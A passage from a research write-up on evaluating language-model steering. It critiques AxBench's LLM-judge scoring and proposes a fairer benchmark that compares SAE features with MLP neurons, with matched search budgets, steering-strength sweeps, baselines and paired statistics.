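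In a small trial, Jørgensen and Hansen asked Danish undergraduates to rate some of the answers. The students tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the judge. The trial found no clear evidence that the judge favoured a particular method, but it was too small to rule this out. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest giving the judge a few rated examples, since AxBench gives it only written instructions.

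Scores for individual concepts are also noisy. With five test answers per concept, changing one answer from 0 to 1.2 moves the concept's score by 0.24, which is more than the average SAE score. Wu and colleagues also used the judge at its default setting, which has some randomness, so the same answer could get a different rating if judged again. Averaging over 500 concepts removes most of this noise from comparisons of whole methods, but it doesn't help show which concepts a method can handle.

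### A fair test of neurons and features

Existing results don't separate the effect of the type of unit from the effect of how researchers chose the units. A fair test would compare MLP neurons with SAE features while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Each neuron should have separate entries for increasing and decreasing its activation. Attention-head coordinates could form a third group. The test should include Llama 3.1 8B as well as a Gemma model, because Gemma's extra normalisation limits what an MLP neuron can add to the residual stream.

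Benchmark designers should write the list of concepts before anyone looks at the autoencoder's dictionary or at descriptions of neurons. The list should include particular phrases, broad topics, writing styles and behaviours such as refusal, since features and neurons may be good at steering different kinds of concepts. If a method can't find a suitable feature or neuron for a concept, it should get the unsteered model's score for that concept, because dropping the concept would reward methods that work on only a few.

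Tests of sparse autoencoder features and neurons should use the same example texts and the same search for both. One version of the test could allow a single unit, chosen by its measured effect on tuning prompts. Another could allow 64 units, with the same optimiser used to choose them and set their strengths. A third could choose units by their written labels alone, as someone without examples would have to. Each version should allow the same amount of computing for the search over features as for the search over neurons. Researchers should report the computing used to train the dictionary separately, because it matters only to some users.

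The examples with and without a concept should come from the same language model. Otherwise, the search can succeed by finding units that respond to a model's writing style, as may have happened with DSI's 81 shared neurons. A different model should judge the results.

Researchers should test each method at many steering strengths rather than report just one. At each strength, they should measure how much the concept increases and how much the next-token probabilities change on unrelated text. They can then compare the methods at several equal levels of disturbance, and separately at each method's best strength. They should choose all strengths using prompts not used for the final scores, and report cases where a method can't reach a required level of disturbance.

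At each level, the test should measure:

- whether answers contain the concept, in outputs of at least a thousand tokens;
- accuracy on questions with known answers, such as MMLU and GSM8K;
- changes in a fixed list of related and unrelated concepts;
- whether the model stops at a sensible point;
- how well the same method removes the concept from answers that would normally include it.

Software can check some of these, including accuracy, output language and repetition. For the rest, people should rate a sample of answers without knowing which method produced each one. The sample should be large enough to show whether the judge treats the methods differently. The judge could also rate every answer several times, which wouldn't be a major expense, since Arad and colleagues paid only $65 for all their ratings.

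Three baselines would make the results easier to interpret. Steering random neurons and random features until they disturb unrelated text as much as the selected ones do would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the scores. A dense vector trained on the same examples would show what a researcher gives up by editing only a few units. Comparison with a good prompt would show whether steering is worth the effort for that behaviour.

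The comparison should be paired, using the difference between each concept's neuron score and feature score. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 on AxBench's scale, 500 concepts would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.04, and 100 concepts about 0.1. The researchers should also repeat the SAE half with dictionaries trained from different random seeds. Otherwise, readers could mistake a result about one dictionary for a result about SAE features in general.
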